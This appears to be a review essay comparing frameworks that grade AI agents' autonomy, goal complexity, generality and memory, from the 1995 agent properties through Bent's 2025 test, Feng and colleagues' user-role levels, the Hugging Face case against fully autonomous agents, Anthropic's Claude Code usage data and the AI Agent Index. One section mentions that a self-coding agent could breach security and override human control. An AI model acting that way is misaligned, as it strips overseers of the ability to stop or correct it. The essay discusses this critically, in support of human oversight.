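Generality is the range of roles, contexts and tasks in which an agent can operate. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel discuss an extreme case, AIXI, the mathematician Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an optimal agent. AIXI can learn any pattern that a computer could produce and act in any environment that a computer could simulate. It is uncomputable, so no real machine can run it.

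For practical purposes, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel build on Morris and colleagues, who define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. Morris and colleagues grade performance separately, by comparison with skilled adults. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have no separate grade for performance, and their levels refer to "mastery" or to operating "successfully" without setting a standard. A chatbot that translates well, gives mediocre legal advice and writes poor poetry could therefore count as covering three domains or only one.

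The levels are also uneven in size. Level 3 covers every system that can handle several domains but not yet most domains of human thought. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both at level 3, although Claude can also operate a computer. The top two levels depend only on cognitive domains, so learning to cook, clean and lay bricks might do little to raise a robot's level.

The generality grade could help a regulator decide between rules for one sector and rules for many. A specialised agent may cause serious harm in its own field but is unlikely to affect several sectors at once. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also link generality to worker displacement. These are good reasons to measure generality, but they do not show that a more general system is more of an agent.

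### Four profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply the scheme to four systems, which they call agents or "proto-agents":

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's driverless car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| AlphaGo | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |

The profiles show that the systems are agentic in different ways. Waymo's car has the highest grades for autonomy and efficacy, but it can only drive. ChatGPT-3.5 can discuss almost anything but needs a person to start each task and check the results.

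Without weights for its dimensions, the scheme cannot rank all four systems. Dung's rule, under which a system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some, gives a partial ranking. Claude ranks above both ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and Waymo's car ranks above AlphaGo. The other three pairs, including Claude and the car, remain unranked because each system scores higher than the other on at least one dimension. This may not matter to a regulator, since a car and an office assistant need different safeguards.

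A profile describes a deployed system, not the underlying model. Adding tools or access to outside knowledge, reasoning or memory can raise several grades at once, and so can moving the model to a more consequential environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore recommend reassessing each deployment regularly. They leave open when a modified agent becomes a different agent that needs a new profile.

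The goal complexity scale leaves little room above current systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already at level 4, and the only abilities above that level are generating unlimited goals and interpreting underspecified objectives. The tasks that agents can complete have since become too long for METR's tests to measure reliably, but much of that progress would not change the grade. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not say how many hours of human work correspond to each level, so task length cannot yet be used to refine the scale.

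### How the dimensions match the 1995 list

| Property in the 1995 list | Nearest dimension | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Autonomy | Keeps the name and the absence of intervention, adds levels, and keeps only part of control over one's own actions and state |
| Reactivity | Efficacy, for perceiving | Omits timely response |
| Pro-activeness | Goal complexity, for goal-directed behaviour | Grades the structure of goals and has no level for initiative |
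| Social ability | None | Dropped |
| None | Efficacy, for the size and importance of effects | Added |
| None | Generality | Added |

Efficacy covers both perceiving and acting, but only acting affects the grade. A system that watches every camera in a city and one that reads a single thermometer both get E.0 if neither can do anything else. Responding an hour too late lowers an agent's grade only if the delay reduces its impact, so efficacy includes little of reactivity beyond the word "perceive".

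Initiative has no level either, though it informally influences the grades. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider ChatGPT-3.5 less autonomous because a person has to initiate tasks, and AlphaGo less autonomous because people have to start the games. Like Nwana in 1996, they treat taking the initiative as part of autonomy. They also use the weak notion of agency, since they do not require an agent to have human-like mental states.

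Having an effect on the world was not a separate property in 1995, but Wooldridge's 1999 definition required an agent to act in an environment. This excluded MYCIN, a medical expert system that only advised its user. Under the efficacy matrix, such advice is an effect in a mediated environment, so MYCIN would get at least E.2, which is ChatGPT-3.5's grade.

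## Bent's 2025 scheme: a minimum test, then degrees

In a paper for AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, Duke University researcher Brinnae Bent proposed a minimum test that a system must pass to count as an agent, and five dimensions for grading the systems that pass. Static expert systems such as MYCIN, simple chatbots and basic classifiers all fail the test. OpenAI's white paper had found no clear line between agents and other systems, and Russell and Norvig had warned in 1995 against using the notion of an agent to divide the world into agents and non-agents. Bent builds on both works but wants a dividing line as well as degrees.

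Her reason is that researchers use the word "agent" for systems with little in common. She describes two papers from the same AI conference that both have "agents" in the title. One links several language models in a hierarchy to make medical decisions. The other uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to train agents for tasks such as hide and seek. A benchmark designed for one system would be of little use for the other. Bent avoids the word "agency" because of its philosophical and sociological associations. She writes that her paper introduces "agenticness", although OpenAI's white paper had already defined that word in 2023.

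### The minimum test

A system must meet three requirements to count as an agent:

- Environmental impact: its actions must alter its environment meaningfully and persistently, in a way that the system or an outside observer can detect. This excludes basic chatbots, which only turn an input into an output.
- Goal-directed behaviour: it must pursue objectives by planning and carrying out several steps, and its goals must adapt to the environment. The objectives can come from outside. This excludes purely reactive systems, such as a language model that chooses each reply from the immediate context alone.
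- State awareness: it must keep and update some representation of the state of its environment, which influences its decisions and persists between interactions. This excludes a model that processes each input separately, with no memory of the last one.

Language models with access to tools may pass or fail the minimum test, depending on how developers build them. Bent accepts that implementation details can make one system pass and another with a similar design fail.

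The requirement about goals is the hardest to apply. Bent rules out "fixed optimization targets", which on a strict reading excludes AlphaGo, since it always maximises its probability of winning. But she also describes an inventory system that only just passes, which keeps its core goal of efficient storage but adapts its approach to urgent orders or a shortage of space. AlphaGo adapts its approach to its opponent's moves, so it could meet the requirement on this looser reading. She also writes that recommendation systems may qualify if they show clear goal-directed behaviour "in optimizing recommendations", although optimisation alone does not meet the requirement.

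Bent's test does not require autonomy, although she notes that it was the one property widely agreed on in the 1990s. A system that waits for a person's approval before every step could meet all three of her requirements, but it would probably not count as an agent under the 1995 list.

Learning is not part of the test either, and one of the agents Bent grades, a vacuum-cleaning robot, cannot learn from experience. Yet she gives expert systems' inability to learn as one reason for excluding them. She could have relied on her other reason, that they do not interact with an environment.

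### Five dimensions at three levels

Each dimension has a threshold, an intermediate and an advanced level, which Bent illustrates with examples:

| Dimension | Threshold | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental interaction | A fixed set of actions in a structured setting (a robotic arm that picks up parts from known places) | A choice of actions to suit the context, with basic use of tools (a delivery robot) | New combinations of actions and tools in an unstructured setting (a household robot that cooks) |
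| Goal complexity | Simple plans for one adaptable goal (an inventory system) | Several goals that affect one another (a project management assistant) | Abstract goals that the system forms and revises (a teaching system that aims to develop critical thinking) |
| Temporal coherence | Short-term memory (a smart home that remembers recent preferences) | Memory that lasts from one conversation to the next (a personal assistant) | Layers of memory over different periods (a research system that recalls methods that failed months ago) |
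| Learning and adaptation | Learning in separate training sessions (a document classifier) | Learning during operation (a quality control system that adapts to new products) | Continuous learning that carries over to new settings (a traffic system that applies one district's lessons to another) |
| Autonomy | Operation within strict limits, with fixed responses to known errors (a trading program) | Diagnosis of problems and a choice of remedies (an inspection drone) | New solutions to new problems (a factory controller that reorganises production after several machines fail) |

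The document classifier is a poor example, because basic classification systems fail Bent's minimum test. She can use it to illustrate a low level of learning, but it should not get a grade for agenticness.

Bent distinguishes autonomy from learning by when an unexpected event affects a system's performance. A system is autonomous if it can keep working when the event happens, and it learns if the event improves its later performance. OpenAI's term "adaptability" covered how well a system reacts to novel circumstances, so much of it falls under autonomy in Bent's scheme.

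Bent acknowledges that the five dimensions are not independent. A system that keeps no record of its experience can hardly learn from it, and a system that handles its environment better can also work alone for longer. A single improvement, such as a larger memory, could therefore raise a system's grades on several dimensions.

### Grading a vacuum cleaner

Bent grades four systems, two of them general types and one theoretical. The grades are qualitative, and she offers them only as illustrations.

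| System | Environmental interaction | Goal complexity | Temporal coherence | Learning and adaptation | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard vacuum-cleaning robot | Threshold | Threshold | Intermediate | Its weakest dimension | Intermediate |
| Personal assistant that uses a language model | Intermediate | Intermediate | Intermediate | Threshold | Intermediate |
| Smallville's simulated characters | Intermediate to advanced | Intermediate | Intermediate to advanced | Intermediate | Intermediate to advanced |
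| Theoretical research system | Advanced | Advanced | Advanced | Advanced | Advanced |

The robot's cameras and bump sensors let it model a room and avoid obstacles but not handle objects, so its environmental interaction is at the threshold level. Its goal complexity is also at the threshold level, because it has one objective, cleaning, and simple strategies for navigating and recharging. It does better on temporal coherence because it stores a map, its cleaning history and the location of its charging station.

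The remaining two grades are harder to justify. Bent says that the robot cannot improve through experience, which puts it below her threshold level for learning. She gives it an intermediate grade for autonomy because it works alone for long periods and can recover from basic errors, for example by returning to its charger when the battery is low. But returning to the charger is a fixed response to a known problem, and she puts such responses at the threshold level.

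Under Dung's rule for comparing systems, Bent's four examples can all be ranked, in the order of the table, but three pairs of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four profiles could not be. Bent's result may be partly due to her choice of examples, which doesn't include a specialist such as a driverless car.

The ranking puts Smallville's characters, who live in a simulated town, above an assistant that makes real phone calls and travel plans. Environmental interaction measures how sophisticated a system's actions are, regardless of their consequences. A regulator who wanted to know which system could do more harm would need a measure like Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy, which gives lower grades to agents in simulations.

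### How the scheme matches the 1995 list

| Property in the 1995 list | Nearest part of Bent's scheme | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Autonomy | Becomes a matter of degree and no longer a requirement; adds recovery from errors; omits control over one's own actions |
| Reactivity | Environmental interaction, for perceiving | Omits timely response |
| Pro-activeness | Goal-directed behaviour in the test; goal complexity in the grades | Adds planning and omits initiative |
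| Social ability | None | Dropped as a separate property |
| None | Learning and adaptation | Added |
| None | State awareness in the test; temporal coherence in the grades | Added |

Social ability still influences some grades. When Bent explains the Smallville characters' grades, she mentions coordination with other agents under environmental interaction and social interactions under autonomy. This fits the 1995 definition of reactivity, which allowed an agent's environment to consist of other agents.

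The 2025 scheme has no separate level for initiative, but a later paper includes a way to measure it. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) keeps the five dimensions and collects ways to test them. Under goal-directed behaviour, it gives a scale of "volition" from a test by Chiappetta and Mahari. A system scores 0 if it acts only when prompted, 2 if it starts simple plans or asks for clarification unprompted, and 3 if it starts multi-step plans by itself. The digital assistant in the 1995 survey would score well on this scale.

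Learning is an addition to the 1995 list but not to the thinking of the time, when most lists treated it as optional.

Bent's five dimensions correspond more closely to a list she attributes to Russell and Norvig than to the 1995 list. She says their agents operate autonomously, perceive their environment, persist over a prolonged period, adapt to change, and create and pursue goals. Each of these properties has a counterpart among her dimensions. She cites the 1995 edition of their textbook, but that edition defines an agent only as something that perceives and acts, so the longer list probably comes from a later edition.

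### Temporal coherence and its predecessors

Bent presents temporal coherence as her addition to OpenAI's four dimensions and defines it as the ability to operate consistently over time through state awareness and memory. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers and wrote that Bent had "recently" coined it. The phrase may be hers, but they searched only publications from 2020 onwards, so they could not have found earlier versions of the idea.

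One such version is temporal continuity, which Franklin and Graesser required of every agent in 1996. They credited the explicit requirement of persistence to researchers at Apple, who had defined an agent in 1994 as "a persistent software entity".

Bent revives this idea but changes the requirement from temporal continuity, which means that a process keeps running, to temporal coherence, which depends on what a system remembers. A thermostat can run for years without any record of yesterday's temperature. An assistant that starts only when its user writes to it still has memory if it reloads its notes each time.

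IBM's 1996 design comes closer to what Bent means by memory. It included a "library" that stored an agent's knowledge so that the agent could recover it the next time it started. Bent made memory both a requirement and a scale, whereas IBM treated the library as a component that agents needed and did not make memory one of its three dimensions.

The meaning changed again in 2026, when Lassiter and Bent described temporal coherence as logical consistency across memory, context and intent. An assistant that remembers every conversation does well under the 2025 definition, but it could do badly under the newer one if it contradicts what it said earlier or loses track of its goal.

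One of the measures they collect seems to fit temporal coherence very well. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Mike's email address and then write to him. The second step depends on a fact from the first. Context retention accuracy is the share of such facts that the agent uses correctly:

*CRA*(*d*) = correct uses at distance *d* / required uses at distance *d*,

where *d* is the number of steps between producing a fact and using it. The proposed pass mark is 95% for tasks of two or three steps and 70% for tasks of eight or more. Lassiter and Bent put this measure under learning and adaptation, although an agent can pass without learning anything that improves its later performance.

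A higher grade for memory is not always desirable. Raji and Bashir point out that an agent's stored data raises privacy questions, such as whether companies may reuse it for a new purpose and whether people can have it erased.

### Matching the two schemes of 2023

Bent writes that Chan and colleagues' scheme and OpenAI's "share significant overlap", but counterexamples to both of her pairings are easy to find.

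Bent pairs independent execution with directness of impact, but a program can have a high degree of one and little of the other. A program that reliably backs up an unused folder every night needs no supervision and changes almost nothing. A program that writes sound investment advice without supervision also executes independently, but its impact is indirect because a client decides whether to buy. A trading program that keeps buying the wrong shares with nobody watching has a very direct impact but does not reliably achieve its goal.

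The match between goal complexity and long-term planning is weaker. The pairing is plausible because difficult goals often take a long time, but a grader could not use one in place of the other. Recognising a rare tumour on a single scan is hard for a human, so it counts towards goal complexity, but it requires no plan. Almost anyone can set aside money each month to pay an annual bill, but doing so requires decisions that depend on one another over a year.

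Half of each scheme has no direct match in the other. Chan and colleagues' underspecification partly overlaps with OpenAI's adaptability, since both concern behaviour that nobody specified in advance. Chan and colleagues' goal-directedness and OpenAI's environmental complexity have no counterpart. In both schemes, agenticness comes in degrees and human involvement matters, but a system that rates highly on one would not necessarily rate highly on the other.

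### Who first treated agency as a matter of degree

Bent credits Wooldridge and Jennings with the first discussion of agenticness as a spectrum, because they described a weak and a stronger notion of agency. But Wooldridge and Jennings called these "two general usages" of the word "agent".

The stronger notion adds mental terms to the four properties of the weak one, so one could sort systems on a very short scale of non-agents, weak agents and strong agents. But moving up this scale does not mean having more autonomy or initiative. If two programs behaved identically but only one was built from explicit beliefs and intentions, only that one would be a strong agent. Wooldridge and Jennings also mention giving an agent human-like attributes through a cartoon face, which would not make it any better at pursuing goals.

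In her history of the term, Bent describes formal definitions that Goodwin developed in 1993, in which an agent is successful to the extent that it accomplishes its task. Success is a matter of degree here, but it measures how well something performs, not how much of an agent it is. Russell and Norvig also allowed for degrees, as did Franklin and Graesser.

IBM's 1996 scheme is a better precedent for Bent's than the 1995 survey, because it graded agency itself and, like Bent's, combined a threshold with degrees. An earlier precedent may exist, but the survey's weak and strong notions of agency are not one.

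### Objections to a new definition

Bent considers the objection that a strict definition could stifle creativity and exclude valuable research. She cites the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who wrote of a "gray zone" between prompting a model once, which is clearly not an agent, and a system that plans, uses tools and works through many steps, which clearly is. Bent replies that the term "agent" is now so broad that it hinders research, and that her dimensions preserve flexibility. But the dimensions apply only to systems that pass the minimum test, so they give no flexibility to a researcher whose gray-zone system fails it.

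Another objection is that five dimensions oversimplify complex systems, especially kinds that nobody has foreseen. Bent replies that she does not reduce agenticness to a yes-or-no property and that researchers can add dimensions later. Her reply defends the grades better than the minimum test, which a system either passes or fails. Adding dimensions would also make it harder to compare a system's new profile with its old one.

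Bent also doubts that anyone could impose new terminology on a decentralised, fast-moving field, and expects resistance from people with established habits. She therefore offers the scheme as a tool for researchers to adopt if they find it useful, and argues that reducing ambiguity is worth the effort of changing. A year later, Lassiter and Bent still found conflicting definitions in a new textbook, a research article and the publications of OpenAI and Anthropic. There was little sign of convergence, though a year is a short time for a field to change its vocabulary.

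The harm caused by inconsistent definitions is also uncertain. Bent's 2025 paper gives many examples of such definitions but does not measure their effects. The follow-up cites Shome and colleagues, who found in 2026 that people using agents were often unsure what the systems could do, and sometimes hesitated to give an instruction because they did not know how far the agent would go. But users could not learn from a shared definition what a particular product would do with their request.

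Bent asks researchers to state which dimensions of agenticness their work addresses and to what degree, and asks benchmark developers to state which dimensions their benchmarks measure. Both groups could do this even if they rejected her minimum test.

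## Scales that grade autonomy alone

Bent left autonomy out of her minimum test for an agent, but two other groups of researchers published scales in 2025 that grade only autonomy. One measures how much an agent involves its user, and the other measures how much the AI model determines what a program does. The same agent can rank high on one scale and low on the other.

Scales that grade autonomy alone are older than the 1995 list of agent properties. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces them to Sheridan and Verplank, who divided the automation of remotely operated undersea equipment into ten levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy levels, adapted from those for driverless cars, belong to the same tradition.

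### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Feng, McDonald and Zhang define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without user involvement. The user is whoever makes the initial request, and may be another AI agent. They name each of their five levels after the user's role.

To illustrate the levels, Feng and colleagues imagine giving one agent the same request five times. The user wants to know how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The agent always has the same model, the same computer and the same tools, which let it browse the web, operate programs, run code and write documents. Only its dealings with the user change:

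- Level 1, the user as operator: the user plans and carries out the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and offers completions when the user writes code. It takes no action unless the user asks for it or approves it.
- Level 2, the user as collaborator: the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user might hand over the reading but keep the data analysis. The user can also change what the agent writes or take over its part at any time.
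- Level 3, the user as consultant: the agent leads the work. It asks which parts of the literature to explore further and checks its references with the user. The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to edit its work or take control.
- Level 4, the user as approver: the agent displays its plan but does not ask for comments. It contacts the user only when it cannot continue alone, for example because it needs a password, or when it needs approval for a consequential action. It chooses a format for the report and asks only for confirmation.
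- Level 5, the user as observer: the agent produces the whole report, including data analysis and charts, from the original request. The user can read a log of its activity and switch it off, but cannot otherwise influence it.

The role names are easy to misread. In an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, which Lassiter and Bent reproduce, the "consultant" is the AI, which takes a substantive role only when a person invokes it, whereas in the 2025 scale the consultant is the user and the agent is in charge. The name of OpenAI's product Operator can also mislead, because Feng and colleagues put it at level 2, where the user is a collaborator.

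Feng and colleagues recommend different levels for different uses and do not treat a higher level as better. They recommend level 1 for high-stakes work that requires expertise, and the two lowest levels for people trying to learn a skill. Level 4 suits tasks with many small decisions and low stakes, but users may stop paying attention and approve whatever the agent proposes, effectively becoming observers.

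### Autonomy as a design choice

The essay's main argument is that autonomy does not follow from capability. A developer can require a very able agent to consult its user before every action, which gives it low autonomy. A much less able agent can have high autonomy if its tasks are simple and well defined. OpenAI's "independent execution" does not separate autonomy from capability, because it includes how reliably a system achieves its goals.

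The argument works better for lowering autonomy than for raising it. A developer can make any agent ask for permission, but an agent that cannot do the job will still fail when it no longer has to ask. Feng and colleagues accept that capability influences autonomy. Arguably, capability limits the levels of autonomy at which an agent is useful, and developers choose among those levels.

The distinction matters for safety testing. AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind have treated the ability to complete certain tasks autonomously, such as earning money, as a sign of increased risk. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that earns money by itself with a level 4 agent that fails to do so because it stops for approval. If one click from a user would let the second agent succeed, the two are about equally risky, but the second would appear safer in a test of unaided success.

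### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government agency, nonprofit or company, certify the highest level at which an agent can operate. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The body would run its own tests and, if the agent passed, issue a digital certificate.

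The certificate would apply only to that combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. If the developer gave the agent a new tool for changing databases, for example, the certificate would need renewing. Other developers could use certificates to choose agents that work well together. A group of only level 1 agents would get stuck waiting for instructions, while a group of level 5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could easily steer or debug it.

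Feng and colleagues suggest determining an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The evaluator chooses a required success rate, *T*, and first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. An agent that reaches *T* gets level 5. Otherwise the evaluator repeats the tasks while acting as an approver, then as a consultant, and so on, until the agent reaches *T*. An agent that needs more help gets a lower level.

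This test partly measures capability, which the essay set out to separate from autonomy. Suppose two agents never ask their users for anything, but only one of them can reach *T*. That one gets level 5. The other fails every round because it cannot accept help, so it gets no level, even though its user is just as much an observer. Raising *T* could also change an agent's level without any change to the agent. An evaluator could avoid both problems by recording when an agent stops for its user, whether or not it goes on to succeed.

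### Who controls the program's flow

The other scale comes from *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They adapted it from a scale by Roucher and colleagues. It grades a system by how far the model, rather than code written by a developer, controls what the program does next.

| Level | What the model determines | What people still determine |
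|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's flow; the program only prints the model's output | The whole flow |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | How the program carries out each path |
| Tool call | How a function runs, including its inputs | What functions the program performs |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
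| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which the system writes and runs | Nothing |

Mitchell and colleagues based the conclusion in their title on a review of research, product descriptions, industry surveys and news articles. They sorted the benefits and risks under 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and considered how each would change at higher levels of autonomy. Some benefits increase, since a more autonomous system needs less guidance and can help with more tasks. But mistakes can build on one another over several steps, and risks to privacy, safety and security increase as people give up control.

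Mitchell and colleagues' case against the top level depends especially on security. At the four lower levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with third parties. A top-level agent writes and runs new code, so it can cause breaches its developers did not foresee and might override human control altogether. Mitchell and colleagues find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, so they recommend systems that keep some human control.

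The analysis gives good reasons for caution, but it is a qualitative review that does not measure how much risk each level adds. It also says that assistance increases with every level by design, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the top level has no clear benefit. Mitchell and colleagues add an example from 1980, when computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching North America and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. The incident is strong evidence for human checks before an irreversible decision, but it has little to do with whether a program writes its own code.

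"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" defines full autonomy in two ways, and its conclusion would forbid much more under the broader definition. In the paper's table of levels, an agent is fully autonomous if it creates and runs new code. That includes a programming assistant that writes a short script and runs it after its user clicks "approve". Elsewhere in the paper, the code must go "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude most such assistants. The conclusion is much easier to defend with this narrower definition.

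Feng and colleagues, who cite this argument, agree that the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but they describe two exceptions. One is an agent in a closed environment, where its actions cannot affect the outside world. There may be no real disagreement here, since a confined agent operates within predefined constraints. The other is work so complex that a user's intervention would make the result worse. Mitchell and colleagues maintain that people should always keep some control, even over a future system with general human-level intelligence. The off-switch that Feng and colleagues include at level 5 might meet that requirement, but only if the user understood enough to know when to use it.

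### Permission, control flow and the 1995 definition

In the 1995 list, an autonomous agent operated without direct intervention and had some control over its actions and internal state. Feng and colleagues grade how far an agent operates without intervention, while Mitchell and colleagues come closer to grading its control over its actions.

The two scales can grade the same program very differently. Suppose a program runs all night with nobody able to intervene and uses a model only to sort each incoming message into one of two folders. Mitchell and colleagues would class it as a router, their second-lowest level, but Feng and colleagues would class its user as an observer, which is their highest level. A programming agent that plans its own steps and writes its own code, but waits for permission before each action, is near the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale and near the bottom of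 Feng and colleagues'. Both programs would be doubtful cases under the 1995 definition, because the first has little control over its actions and the second cannot act without a person's permission.

Neither scale grades an agent's control over its internal state or its ability to refuse a request, which Wooldridge's agents had. Feng and colleagues come closest in their distinction between levels 2 and 3. At level 2 the user is a collaborator and can change the agent's work directly, while at level 3 the user is a consultant and may have to send the agent a message. Even at level 3, they expect the agent to make the changes its user requests. Mitchell and colleagues' multi-step agent decides whether to continue, but their scale does not cover whether it can refuse a task or who can alter its memory. An agent that rewrote the program it runs on would have much control over its internal state,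 but most of the code that agents write, such as a script to draw a chart, leaves that program unchanged.

A high level of autonomy does not imply much initiative either. Feng and colleagues' level 1 agent suggests searches that nobody asked for, while their level 5 agent may do nothing until it receives a request. Mitchell and colleagues say that present-day agents realise some of the ideas in the 1995 survey, but their levels do not measure "proactivity" or "reactivity", which they define in a separate list of things agents can do.

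### How much autonomy people give Claude

Both scales classify systems by design and do not show how people use them. Anthropic has published two studies of that use. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and with agents that other companies had built on its models. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each of these sessions and attributed each decision to the user or to Claude.

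| Measure in Claude Code | Result | Aspect of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Working time before Claude stops | Median of about 45 seconds; the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026 | Absence of intervention |
| Sessions in which the user approves all actions in advance | About 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions; over 40% by 750 sessions | Permission |
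| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% among new users; about 9% among experienced ones | Direct intervention |
| Decisions that the user makes | About 70% of planning decisions and 20% of execution decisions | Control over actions |

The working times give some support for separating autonomy from capability. Anthropic notes that the longest turns lengthened gradually, without a jump each time it released a better model. That suggests capability was not the only cause. Users were also attempting more ambitious tasks, and the product was improving. Working time is an imperfect measure, because a faster model can do the same work in a shorter turn. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

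Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares the working times with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but acknowledges that the working times measure elapsed time while METR's estimate measures difficulty. Figures from Anthropic's own staff are more useful. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

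The approval figures suggest that the developer does not decide autonomy alone. Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default, but users can turn this off, and experienced users do so more often. Anthropic describes autonomy as the joint result of the model, the user and the product's design. Under Feng and colleagues' proposal, a certificate for Claude Code would therefore have to cover its most permissive setting, even if most people never used it.

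Experienced users also interrupt more. A user who approves everything in advance while watching and correcting the agent is closest to a consultant, but a level 3 agent seeks its user's advice, whereas here the user decides when to step in. This user is no longer an approver, and does more than an observer, who can only switch the agent off. Anthropic cites this pattern in arguing against rules that would require a person to approve every action. The company has a commercial interest in the question, and the interruption rate alone does not show whether users catch the mistakes that step-by-step approval would have caught.

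The same study allows a rough check on whether risk increases with autonomy. Claude rated the autonomy and risk of 998,481 individual actions by agents, most of them other companies', on scales from 1 to 10. Groups of automated system health checks averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Mitchell and colleagues' claim is about giving a system more control, so these comparisons between different tasks do not refute it. But they show that a high autonomy score is a poor guide to risk unless one also knows what the agent is doing. The ratings are approximate because Claude had no fixed criteria for each score and could not always tell real actions from simulated ones.

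The share of decisions an agent makes comes closest to the 1995 idea of control over one's own actions. People mostly decide what to do, and Claude mostly decides how to do it. Anthropic found that Claude took about 16 actions per prompt when it made over 80% of the planning decisions, but about eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions. So control over actions and freedom from intervention tend to increase together in practice, although the two 2025 scales grade them separately.

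### What the AI Agent Index requires

The AI Agent Index uses Feng and colleagues' levels to help decide which products to list. Its first edition, which Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Develop an AI Agent Index to Inform Governance of Agentic Systems* describes, had 67 systems and took its criteria from Chan and colleagues. For the 2025 edition, Staufer and colleagues considered 95 candidates and admitted 30. Each had to meet four criteria for agency:

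- Autonomy: at least Feng and colleagues' level 2.
- Goal complexity: at least three uses of tools without help, in pursuit of a broad goal and without step-by-step instructions.
- Environmental interaction: the ability to change things on a computer and choose among tools.
- Generality: the ability to handle underspecified instructions and adapt to new tasks.

A product also had to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without programming skills, and it needed some sign of influence, such as a developer worth at least $1 billion. A specialised legal agent could therefore be left out even if it met all four criteria for agency.

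The autonomy requirement is inexact. Staufer and colleagues equate Feng and colleagues' level 2 with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's intermediate level, at which a system does most tasks alone and relies on its principal for critical decisions. That seems closer to Feng and colleagues' level 3 or 4. A product that shares the work equally with its user would meet the requirement under level 2 but not under the intermediate level.

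Staufer and colleagues also found that many products cover a range of levels. Chat assistants were mostly at levels 1 to 3, but a single product could have ordinary chat at level 1 and a "deep research" mode at levels 3 to 5. Agents that operate a web browser were at levels 4 and 5. Business platforms were at levels 1 and 2 while people designed an agent, but the finished agent often ran at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an event such as a new email. Nobody makes a request at that moment, so it is unclear who the "user" is in Feng and colleagues' sense, though it is presumably whoever set up the trigger.

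These grades are based on public documents and demonstrations, not experiments, so they describe what companies disclose about their products, and the documents were often incomplete. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop the agent in four products that can act autonomously, including IBM's watsonx, although even level 5 is supposed to include an off-switch. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the 30 products had frontier levels of autonomy, and only four of those 13 had published safety evaluations of the agent itself.

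Lassiter and Bent, citing Jovanović and Campbell, write that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, while the Index puts several products at level 5. Both can be right, because scales define their highest level differently. A browser agent that finishes one errand with no chance for its user to intervene is at the highest level of Feng and colleagues' scale, but it is far from the highest level of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, which requires a system to perform all tasks without oversight.

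## What the newer schemes dropped from the 1990s list

A scale that grades only autonomy has to leave out the other three properties of the 1995 list. The four schemes with several dimensions had room for them, but none has a dimension for social ability, initiative or timely response, and none grades an agent's control over its internal state. Traces of all four remain, mostly in examples and footnotes:

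| Missing dimension | Chan and colleagues | Shavit and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Bent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social ability | None | Environments with several stakeholders | Influence through human intermediaries | Mentioned in explaining one system's grades |
| Initiative | Underspecification, in part | None among the components | Generating goals, at the top level of goal complexity | None |
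| Timely response | None | Speed, as a property of some goals | Speed, as a possible addition to efficacy | None |
| Control over internal state | None | None | None | Memory, but not who controls it |

None of these papers explains why it leaves out social ability, timely response or control over internal state. They say more about who sets an agent's goals, which is relevant to initiative. They are most explicit about mental vocabulary, which was part of the strong notion of agency rather than one of the four properties.

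### Traces of social ability

In the 1995 list, social ability mainly meant interacting with other programs, but what remains of it in the newer schemes mostly concerns people. Shavit and colleagues treat the involvement of several stakeholders as one sign of a complex environment. But success in such an environment does not show that a system has social ability, since a payroll system has staff, managers and a tax office as stakeholders and need not communicate with any of them.

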